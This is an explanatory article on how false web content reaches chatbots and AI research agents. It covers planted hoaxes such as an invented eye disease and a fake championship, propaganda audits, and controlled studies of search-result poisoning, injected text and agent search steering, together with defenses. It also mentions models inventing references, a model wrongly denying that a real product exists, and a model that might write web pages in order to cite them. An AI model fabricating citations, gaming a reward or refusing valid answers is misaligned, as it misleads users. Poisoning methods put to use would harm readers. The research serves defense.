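In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition to show her students where language models get their information. As she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, many models learn from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages, so she put a traceable false term where Common Crawl might collect it. She also made up a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to treat both as good sources. She published only two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

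She called the condition bixonimania. It supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. The name was a clue that the condition was fake, since doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

The papers were deliberately absurd. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was made up. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, for its work in "advanced trickery". A specialist who missed the jokes could still have noticed the scientific errors. The paper gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and sorts patients into Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI.

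The references were false too. Two of the nine are dated 2023 and have bixonimania in their titles, although Osmanovic Thunström didn't publish the word until 2024. These dates are anachronisms, like the postal code on the Getty's kouros letters. Searching for either title would have shown that the reference was invented.

The chatbots missed all of this. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

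The chatbot's answer depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Osmanovic Thunström described only her supposed symptoms, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, so a patient with sore eyes would have needed some persistence to get the false diagnosis. Anyone who asked about bixonimania by name, however, was asking about a disease that only its inventor had described.

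Copilot can search the web and probably found the pages that way, although Osmanovic Thunström presents the result as a lesson about training data. Copilot gave its answer within weeks of the first posts, before the second preprint appeared on 6 May, and developers usually take longer than that to train and release a model. Later answers could have come from either search or training data.

By November 2024 the fake disease had reached a medical journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. In discussing screens, the article described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light. This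 offered a convenient explanation for the difference in screen time, but the disease didn't fit the patients. The preprint described pink eyelids, while the article recorded brown or brownish-black pigmentation in 246 of the 250 patients and bluish grey in the other four.

The journal, Cureus, retracted the article on 30 March 2026. It did so after *Nature* asked about the reference, according to Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The editors' notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives as its reasons three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and a loss of confidence in the article's "accuracy or provenance". The article's authors disagreed with the decision. They have a point, because one bad reference doesn't show that the measurements of 250 patients are wrong. But it is hard to see how anyone could have read the cited preprint and still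 treated the disease as real.

For 16 months, a chatbot could have found a peer-reviewed article that mentioned bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made models more likely to treat the disease as real. The article added no independent evidence, because everything it said about bixonimania came from her invention. In March 2026 ChatGPT told Nature that the condition was probably made up, and a few days later said it was real. On 10 April the preprint server replaced the second paper with a page headed *Withdrawn*, nearly two years after posting it.

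### One false page on an empty subject

Thomas Germain, who invented the hula-hooping police officers, had tried the same thing earlier. He told Scientific American that he had received a tip that AI answers were easy to manipulate. In February 2026 he spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist.

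Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, according to the extract from Germain's report in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while the systems seemed to take the article more seriously. They should have given the added line no weight, because it came from the same person as the rest of the page.

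Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic show a flat line. Nobody had been looking for the best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism, so nobody had written about them and Germain had no competition. That changed once the press covered his stunt. A reader commenting under Schneier's post on 25 February pasted an answer from the chatbot Grok that called Germain's article deliberately fake and listed the press coverage. One pasted answer is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect once reliable pages existed.

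In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, published in April 2026, security engineer Ron Stoner describes inventing a world championship win in 6 Nimmt!, a real German card game. Stoner deliberately chose a game that, as far as Stoner knows, has no world championship. Stoner bought the web address 6nimmt.com for about $12 and used a machine-written press release about a victory in Munich. Stoner then added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article, citing the press release. The work took about 20 minutes, and several leading chatbots named Stoner as the champion when asked.

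Stoner chose the game because it was real, no genuine champion contradicted the claim, and a search for the champion returned perhaps ten useful pages. The Kew forger may have reasoned similarly. Stoner's website and Wikipedia also seemed to confirm each other, although Wikipedia was only repeating the website. Stoner didn't test the website without the Wikipedia edit, so it's unclear how much the edit helped.

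The edit went up in early 2025 and stayed until Stoner published the account. Someone then removed it within minutes. Stoner argues that any model trained on Wikipedia during that time may have permanently learned the claim about the championship. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only chatbots that could search the web.

For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Mateusz Makosiewicz (2025) gave AI systems several false stories about a company he had invented, a maker of luxury paperweights called Xarumei. The name had returned no Google results. He built the company a website, then published an official FAQ there and planted three sources that contradicted the FAQ and one another: a blog post, a Reddit discussion with a supposed insider, and an "investigation" on Medium. He asked eight AI products 56 questions, many with false premises.

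The Medium article was the most effective planted source. It debunked some of the claims in the other planted sources, then made up a founder and a warehouse in Portland, Oregon. Gemini, Google's AI Mode, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot all relied on it over the official site. Before the sources were planted, Gemini often did not treat the brand as real. Afterwards, Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37–39% of their answers. The two versions of ChatGPT did so in less than 7% of theirs and cited the official site in 84%.

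Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for monitoring what AI systems tell people about a brand, and he advises companies to publish more about themselves and monitor their mentions. His scoring also treats the official site as the truth, although he had made that up as well. ChatGPT cited the site accurately when it told one questioner that the nonexistent company had never faced a lawsuit. Claude kept answering, correctly, that there was no such brand, but apparently because it never found any of the pages. A system that fails to find a false page looks as resistant as one that reads and rejects it. Claude's good result in Germain's test is uncertain for the same reason.

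### Sites posing as local news

The people who planted these false sources all admitted it, but no one has admitted to building a network of political websites before the American midterm elections of November 2026. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported on the network on 30 October, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises NPR's findings.

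Ten of the sites looked like local news outlets, and each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, described itself as covering south-west Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about the candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, it put him first and cited the Beacon.

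NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google 37 questions on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 answers. Gemini never cited the sites, though it declined to answer seven questions. They did not appear in Google's AI Overviews or on its first page of results either, although at least one of them had ranked above Ballotpedia, an established election reference site, on Google earlier that month. Google said it had found a policy violation and taken action, which may explain part of the difference.

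NPR asked each question only once, though chatbots can give different answers to the same question. After OpenAI responded to the findings, NPR repeated one query five times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

The ten sites belonged to a group of 37 identified by VisionHeight, a digital security firm. All but one were registered within eight minutes on 15 September. Like the shared typewriters at Kew, the timing suggests a common origin but doesn't identify who was responsible. The Democratic party's House campaign committee and one of the promoted candidates denied involvement, and McCann didn't respond.

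Most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to genuine material such as voting records. Unlike the invented disease, much of what ChatGPT cited may therefore have been true, but the sites misrepresented who had written it. A voter who read that McCann had the most detailed affordability plan would want to know whether a reporter had compared the candidates' plans or a supporter had written up one of them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had already tested ten chatbots in 2024 on claims from 167 sites that posed as local news outlets and served Russian interests.

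### Audits of foreign propaganda

The audits of state propaganda had more encouraging results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, covered 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard chose the stories and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard then put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

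The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots challenged the question when asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

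NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search and found that the chatbots failed less often, even though the criteria favored the search engines. A chatbot failed if its answer didn't challenge the falsehood at all, while a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood without challenging it. A page with one good link among several bad ones therefore passed, although a user might click on a bad one.

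The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. Some included a warning, but not always where people would see it. Meta AI repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to the magazine Le Point. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had published no such report. Only in the sixth paragraph did Meta AI mention that it could find no official confirmation.

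An earlier study, using a different measure, found less repetition of propaganda. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, tested chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the disinformation and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

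The 5% is not directly comparable with the roughly one-quarter of answers that failed to debunk a story in 2026, because NPR also counted muddled answers as failures. Both studies were also small. The 416 answers came from repeating 13 questions, so different questions could have changed the result considerably.

A chatbot can also mislead readers by citing a bad source it doesn't endorse. Of the 30 other answers with Pravda links, about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes a fabricated story seem merely disputed.

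### Are propagandists feeding the models?

Alyukov and colleagues were responding to a much more alarming figure from NewsGuard, which reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated Pravda claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with false stories for them to learn in training or retrieve in a search. Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions or its scoring rules, had used obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and had included in its count some answers that identified the claims as disinformation.

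The researchers proposed that data voids explained the Pravda citations better than grooming did. They argued that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all types of question. But 14 of the 34 came from questions adapted from NewsGuard's report, and the other 20 came from the researchers' own narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from the three broad questions about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked.

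This is good evidence that the flood of articles hadn't affected answers on well-covered subjects, but weaker evidence about what the propagandists intended. Someone trying to influence chatbots would do well to publish on subjects that nobody else covers, as Stoner did, and this would produce the same pattern of citations. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. A propagandist can groom chatbots by publishing where a data void exists, so both explanations can be true of the same answer.

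Their results are also consistent with influence that citations wouldn't reveal. Gemini supported disinformation in 13.5% of its answers in each country, which works out at 14 of the 21 cases, but nearly all the links to the Pravda network came from Copilot. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites, or agreed with the question, and the results don't show which.

The clearest evidence that anyone is writing for chatbots comes from the fake local news sites, which belong to one American network. The sites explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and wrote many of their articles as questions and answers. Each site also had an "llms.txt" file, a plain-text list of its articles for language models to read. Most websites don't have one. This evidence doesn't establish what the operators of Pravda want, because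 it comes from a different network.

### How much data voids explain

False pages are more likely to make up everything an AI system reads on a question when there is little competing material. Suppose a system reads five pages drawn at random from those available. If half of the available pages are false, the chance that all five are false is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If nine in ten are false, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and if all are false, it is 100%. Search engines don't draw at random, and a system can read an accurate page and still rely on a false one, but a campaign that fails on a popular subject could easily succeed on one that few other pages cover.

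The cases mostly fit this pattern:

| Case | Reliable material on the exact question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania, by name | None at first | Chatbots described it as real |
| Bixonimania, by symptoms | Plenty, on other conditions | A chatbot suggested it last |
| Hot-dog ranking | None | Google and ChatGPT repeated it, Claude did not |
| 6 Nimmt! champion | None | Several chatbots repeated it |
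| Fake local news | Some | ChatGPT cited it in 19 of 37 answers, Gemini in none |
| Pravda claims, narrow questions | Little | 34 of 320 answers cited the network |
| Pravda claims, broad questions | Plenty | None of 96 answers cited the network |
| State propaganda, 2026 | Usually some | Chatbots debunked about three-quarters |

The comparisons within the bixonimania case and within the Pravda study are the most useful, because the false material was the same and only the question changed. But a narrow question also repeats more of the false page's words, which would raise that page in the search results whether or not better pages existed. Alyukov and colleagues wrote some of their questions to match Pravda stories closely, so their test can't fully separate the effect of shared wording from the effect of a lack of better pages.

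Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. All 15 stories in NPR's test had been prominent enough for NewsGuard to investigate, so they were probably easier to check than the average falsehood. Chatbots can search in several languages, which may make some voids smaller. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that one conspiracy theory had been debunked only in Turkish, and that a chatbot found and summarised the debunking for him.

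But data voids can't explain why systems gave different answers to the same question. Bing's summaries did much worse than Google's on the 2026 propaganda, although both companies index the public web. ChatGPT relied on the fake local news sites when Gemini did not, even though there was plenty of genuine information about the elections those sites covered. This may be partly because the questions were so specific. Many reliable pages mention a House candidate, but few compare the candidates' affordability plans. When asked about five Michigan city council candidates, ChatGPT cited the network every time.

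The experiments are also weak evidence of how often planting works. Somebody whose fake champion failed to appear in any chatbot would have had less reason to write about it, so published attempts probably succeeded more often than typical ones. The audits give rates, but only for the questions their designers chose. Neither shows how often ordinary users encounter planted sources, which may be almost never for many data voids, since few people ask about the subject.

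A planter can get around this by giving people a reason to ask. Someone who hears the word "bixonimania" and looks it up will use a search term for which the false pages have no competition. Companies can correct such answers once they know about them, as Microsoft did by removing its summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent it. The companies learned of these answers from the testers, and Stoner's false champion stayed on Wikipedia for over a year, until Stoner confessed.

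## Controlled tests of AI research agents with false evidence

In a controlled test, researchers run an AI agent on the same questions with and without false pages, changing one feature of the pages at a time. This lets them measure how often the agent repeats false material and identify which features affect the result, whereas a false page on the live web can show only that an AI system will repeat it. The researchers use a closed copy of the web or alter search results before they reach the agent, so no real reader sees the false material.

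### One false claim in three forms

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built HAE-GEO, a controlled test based on shopping. They invented 154 brands in eight categories, including sunscreen, power banks and liver supplements, and mixed false pages about them with 72,039 real web pages. Ten AI agents each answered 120 questions. Half were requests for a recommendation or comparison, and the rest were requests to verify something. For up to ten rounds, an agent could search or open pages it had found. Searches returned only titles, addresses and dates.

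The brand, the false claim and the number of false pages stayed the same for each question. Only the presentation changed:

| Level | How the claim appears | Typical page |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare assertion | With little support | Personal or forum post |
| 2. Natural context | Inside a plausible article that is partly true | Guide, ranking or review |
| 3. Apparent corroboration | With ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback that seem to confirm it | Several pages that look official or evidence-based |

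Let E mean that the agent saw the brand on a false page, A that it provisionally accepted the brand, V that it verified, and Y that its final answer endorsed the brand. The three main measures are:

fooled rate = P(Y | E)

verification rate = P(V | E)

recovery rate = P(not Y | E, A, V after A)

Even calling the brand "worth considering" counts as an endorsement. To count as verifying, an agent must search for independent evidence about the brand and then open a new page that the researchers didn't plant. The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent accepted the brand and verified afterwards.

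Each agent ran once with an ordinary prompt and once with a cautionary one, with instructions to be wary of unfamiliar brands, check important claims against independent sources, and watch for sources that only seem to confirm each other.

| | Bare assertion | Natural context | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled rate, ordinary prompt (average of the ten models) | 43% | 48% | 51% |
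| Fooled rate, cautionary prompt | 28.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| Verification rate, ordinary prompt | About 2% | About 2% | About 2% |
| Verification rate, cautionary prompt | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.2% |

The warning helped at every level. But warned agents verified at least as often at level 3 as at level 1 and still endorsed the brand more often at level 3, so a drop in checking can't explain the rise in endorsements. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap", in which unreliable evidence becomes harder to discount when it comes with signs of credibility. They also had an AI judge score, from 0 to 2, how well each agent recognised the false evidence as unreliable. With the ordinary prompt, the average score fell from 1.02 at level 1 to 0.33 at level 3. With the cautionary prompt, it started higher and fell by 0.51.

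The name describes only part of this result. With the cautionary prompt, most of the rise in endorsement came from presenting the claim in a plausible article instead of as a bare assertion. Adding apparent corroboration raised endorsement by another 2.3 points, which could be due to chance at this sample size.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about corroboration. It tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Gemini 3 Flash recommended a product 39% of the time when one false source promoted it, 55% with two different false sources and 77% with three. Showing the model several copies of one source made little difference. The number of different sources apparently influenced the model, even though one attacker had supplied them all.

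The ten models in HAE-GEO didn't all follow the average. With the cautionary prompt, five were fooled more often at each successive level, including Claude Opus 4.8, whose rate rose from 17.2% to 19.6% and then 33.3%. Three, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, were fooled most often at level 2. GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B were fooled slightly less often as the evidence became more elaborate. The percentages imply that each model saw a false brand in only about 60 runs per level, so differences of a few points mean little. The effect of the cautionary prompt also varied by model. At level 1, it reduced Kimi K3's fooled rate from 37.5% to 10.9% but left GPT-5.6 Sol's at 33.3%.

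With the cautionary prompt, 9 of 11 runs recovered at level 1, 6 of 9 at level 2 and 2 of 3 at level 3. These are too few runs to show that recovery became harder at higher levels, because the 95% interval for 2 of 3 is roughly 21% to 94%. In total, 17 of the 23 runs recovered. According to the paper's abstract, cautionary prompting "rarely converts verification into recovery", but in fact agents usually recovered in these runs and rarely verified a brand after accepting it.

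Verification was also difficult because the brands were invented. Genuine pages could show only that nobody else mentioned them, so the agent had to treat the absence of other mentions as evidence. That absence is strong evidence against a supposed bestseller but much weaker evidence against a small new brand.

Bi and colleagues tested two models with and without explicit reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering. With the cautionary prompt, reasoning reduced the fooled rate from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. Both models also became better at recognising false evidence. Letting them search repeatedly, instead of giving them one fixed set of pages, also made them endorse false brands less often, but it didn't reliably make them better at recognising false evidence. An agent can therefore leave out a false brand without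 noticing that anything is wrong with the evidence, in which case it can't warn the reader.

### Thirteen words on a popular page

It may be possible to influence an agent without publishing a new page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech added text to pages that agents were already reading. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, all running GPT-4o-mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can contribute. The same few pages kept coming up, including one YouTube video that appeared for 11 different questions about comparing products, so an attacker wouldn't have to guess a user's exact question.

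For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the page of this type that came up most often. Before the agent received that page's search extract, they added about 13 words to it promoting an invented product or business.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
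| Report named the invented product or business | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that received the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of the reports cited the planted text. In the results, that range is the share of reports that named the invented product or business once the agent had received the page (last row of the table). Luo and colleagues repeat the abstract's version in their survey of the field, and their sentence would pass a support check against the abstract.

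In a second test, the researchers planted about 130 words at the end of full Reddit threads, where they made up less than 4% of the retrieved text. Reports still named the invented product or business in 30–53% of the runs that received the planted words. STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company every time it received the altered page, but never an invented cryptocurrency. Each topic had only about 16 questions, so this difference between topics is suggestive at best.

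After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there. The researchers then asked Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements, and its reports named a nonexistent compound in 10% of cases.

### How a false page changes the search

*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how false documents steer an agent's later searches. In one example, a question about commercial nuclear fusion, the false documents argued that the mainstream approach had failed and that an alternative called sonofusion was taking over. The agent then set itself a subtask on sonofusion, and searches on that topic were likely to return more of the false documents.

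To measure the damage, they extracted 30 claims from each report and had a language model mark those that matched the false documents. Each claim has a weight w, from 4 for a plain factual claim to 8 for one that shapes how the reader sees the whole topic:

score = (sum of w over matching claims) / (sum of w over all claims)

The researchers chose these weights without calibrating them against the effect on real readers. Across 25 questions, five false documents produced an average score of 26.4%.

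The researchers then separated the effect of the research plan from the effect of the number of false documents. They took the lists of subtasks from runs with one and five false documents, and ran each list again with one or five available to the searches:

| Source of the plan | One false document available | Five false documents available |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one false document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
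| Run with five false documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first plan, adding four false documents made no difference, probably because the agent rarely searched for anything they covered. Changing only the plan raised the score by 8.7 points. The bottom-right cell repeats the conditions of the main test, which scored 26.4%, so the gap of about three points between them may be ordinary variation between runs, but the plan's effect is clearly larger. Auction catalogues helped John Drewe in a similar way by referring bidders to the archive where he had planted his records.

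Pan and colleagues defended the agent by repeating the user's original question whenever it planned its next step. On ten questions, this reduced the score from 38.5% to 18.3%, and the reports also scored higher for quality.

In November 2026, Luo and colleagues described a way to steer an agent's search while staying on the subject. In a closed test of product recommendations, they planted pages that introduced an invented measure of quality, on which the third-best product did well. The agents ranked that product first in 16% of runs when each category had 18 genuine pages, and in 28% when it had six. When the same number of planted pages openly called the product the best instead, the agents ranked it first in 0% and 6% of runs, respectively. Genuine pages contradicted the open promotion but did not discuss the invented measure, so the planted pages had in effect created a data void within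 a well-covered subject.

Luo and colleagues also tried discarding any follow-up search that strayed too far from the original question. They describe this method as following Pan and colleagues, but it differs from repeating the question. It did not change how often the planted pages succeeded. A search for an obscure quality measure looks like sensible research, and agents often found the planted pages in their first round of searches anyway.

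### Claims the agent did not test

In other cases, the agent has no obvious way to refute a claim. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied agents that analyse security flaws in software, using one false write-up for each problem. They sort claims by the evidence that an agent could use against them:

1. The code or other files in front of the agent settle the question.
2. The files don't settle it, but the model knows enough to judge.
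3. Neither is enough, for example because the claim is about how an outside component behaves when it runs.

In a test using false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the claims about three famous, well-documented ones. It accepted seven of the eight claims about vulnerabilities from after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, about the database Redis, by citing specific technical knowledge. An earlier model had accepted that claim, so better models can reject more false claims.

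Park and colleagues report that models consistently accept claims in the third group. This finding is partly circular, because they assigned the real vulnerabilities to groups partly by which claims the models had accepted. The contrast between old and recent vulnerabilities is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the grouping. The claims in the third group may also have been testable. An agent could have checked a component's exact version or run the component to see what happened, but none tried.

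### What warnings and filters cost

Several of these studies tested a prompt that told the agent to check its sources. It always reduced the overall success of the false material, but by very different amounts:

| Test | Effect of the false material | Ordinary prompt | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues, ten models at level 3 | Agent endorsed an invented brand | 51% | 39% |
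| Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | Agent recommended the attacker's choice | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | Agent recommended the attacker's choice | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| Luo and colleagues, two models | Agent ranked the wrong product first | 20.0% | 8.8% |
| Park and colleagues, five security challenges | Agent relied on a false technical claim | 100% | About 0% |

The security agents probably improved most because they could examine the source code once they stopped relying on the false write-up. A shopping agent that distrusts a review has no comparable evidence to examine.

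Part of the improvement in Luo and colleagues' test came from agents giving fewer answers. Without any false pages, the two models chose the best product every time with the ordinary prompt. With the cautionary prompt, this fell to 86.2%, mostly because they sometimes declined to choose. In HAE-GEO, the warning added an average of 1.8 searches or page visits per question and increased the text the models processed by about a quarter. The judge also rated all ten models' answers as less useful with the warning, though for some the difference was tiny.

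A model can also be suspicious without a warning. In Chen and colleagues' main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice. But when they asked it about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, with no false pages present, it wrongly denied in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on was a genuine option. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly, but recommended an invented add-on in all ten once false pages were added. A test that counts only successful attacks would have missed Claude's mistakes.

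Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-written content, which stops attacks through those sites but also removes genuine advice. Co-STORM then read an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. The researchers write in their abstract that blocking the sites degrades the reports, but the measured quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that their scores barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible but means that they haven't measured the main drawback of filtering.

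The researchers also considered having a language model screen the material before the agent used it. Screening only the user-written pages would increase model calls by 7–11%, and screening every page would increase them by 33–61%. They did not test how well screening would work. They tested software that looks for unnatural text, but it performed poorly because the planted sentences were more fluent than genuine posts.

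Luo and colleagues designed a filter based on provenance. It flags pages that the agent found by searching for a concept only one website had mentioned, and tells the agent not to base its conclusion on those pages alone. The filter reduced the planted pages' success rate from 20.0% to 15.0% without affecting the agents' choices when there were no false pages. It made almost no difference when the attacker mentioned the concept on a second website, because it counted websites without checking who was behind them.

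### From shopping to scholarship and law

Most of these tests are about products and services rather than scholarly or legal evidence. A new brand with few reviews is not suspicious, whereas a real clinical trial or court judgment should leave traces elsewhere, such as a registry entry or a case number, so an agent that checks has more to look for. However, many scholarly questions have only a few relevant pages, and sparse coverage made Luo and colleagues' agents easier to mislead.

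Two studies come closer to scholarly work. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave agents one misleading document while they worked on tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a standard set of research questions. The share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7% on average. Yet models that judged the documents separately consistently classified them as misleading. Evidently, an agent that can spot a misleading document in isolation won't necessarily do so during a long task.

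*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI systems that carry out scientific research. The researchers added one fabricated dataset, supported only by an unsubstantiated description file. In 49.56% of runs, the final write-up included the false findings without any caveat. Fabricated data that denied an effect worked about as well as data that exaggerated one, and some systems began to treat the existing dataset as suspect. These results suggest that the problem is not limited to shopping.

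There is less evidence about law. Chen and colleagues' legal questions were about how to get something done, so that the agent could recommend a service. They don't show whether an agent would accept a forged judgment or a false account of a precedent.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Pan and colleagues used it along with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. All three models are now old. HAE-GEO included the more recent Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. These may resist false evidence better, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the Redis claim, but more capable models don't always do so. In Chen and colleagues' test, the small GPT-5.4-mini recommended the attacker's choice in 0.8% of cases, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 21.2%.

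These percentages don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to get a corrupted answer. The fooled rate in HAE-GEO counts only runs in which the agent saw a false page, and Chen and colleagues made sure that a false page would appear. On the real web, a false page must first rank highly enough for an agent to find it. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found none that had tested the whole process on a commercial research product. One of the 34, *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, included Gemini Deep Research, but Luo and colleagues class its setting as simulated. Researchers have an ethical reason to avoid a live test, since the false pages could mislead real users.

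## When an AI model produces the evidence it cites

An AI model can produce false evidence as well as read it. A forger may ask a model for a certificate, or an owner may ask about a painting and believe a history the model made up. If training rewards convincing citations, a model that can write to the web might create a page and then cite it.

### Certificates written on request

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that fraudsters were using chatbots to write invoices, provenance documents and certificates of authenticity. According to Fakti's summary of the report, *Fraudsters are using AI to generate art authenticity documents* (2025), collectors were submitting such documents for valuations and insurance claims.

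One claims adjuster received dozens of appraisal certificates for a collection of decorative paintings. They looked convincing until the adjuster noticed that every painting had the same description. ForkLog's *AI Utilised for Forging Art Documentation* gives the same account. But Wilkins, in *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art*, writes that clues in the metadata, the details a file carries about how and when someone made it, led the adjuster to conclude that the whole collection was fake. The first account is probably right, since Fakti quotes the adjuster on the identical descriptions. Like the shared typewriters at Kew, the repeated text suggests that the certificates had a common origin, but it doesn't show that the paintings were fake.

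A more careful claimant could have asked the model for a different description of each painting. Grace Best-Devereux, an adjuster at the claims firm Sedgwick, checks metadata for signs of AI but told the newspaper that she might soon be unable to spot a forgery from its wording.

John Drewe forged his provenance papers with scissors, glue and an old typewriter, and he invented a firm to authenticate a painting. "You don't have to invent a professorial expert anymore," Harry Smith of the valuation firm Gurr Johns says in ArtDependence's *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* (2025). A model can write letters from a supposed dealer, scholar and previous owner, each in a different style, so differences in style are now weaker evidence that different people wrote them. The brokers and adjusters gave examples but no counts, so it is unclear how common these forgeries are.

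### Histories that owners believed

Other owners did not mean to deceive anyone. They asked a chatbot about their artwork and believed the references it invented. According to ForkLog, a co-founder of the art research firm Flynn & Giovani said that a model has to give an answer, so with enough information, "somewhere an LLM will guess". Models can decline to answer, as some did when asked for missing biomedical references, but they still invent many.

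Questioning an honest owner may not expose the invention, because the owner believes the story and has no forged letterheads at home. Looking up the named sale or catalogue usually exposes it, but this is harder if the model happens to name a real sale with vaguely described lots, like the one at Silverton Park.

### The WebGPT warning

WebGPT was an early AI system that searched the web and cited what it found. To build it, OpenAI first trained its language model GPT-3 to copy people researching questions in a text-based browser. People then compared the system's answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answers they would prefer. OpenAI used the second model's scores as the reward for further training.

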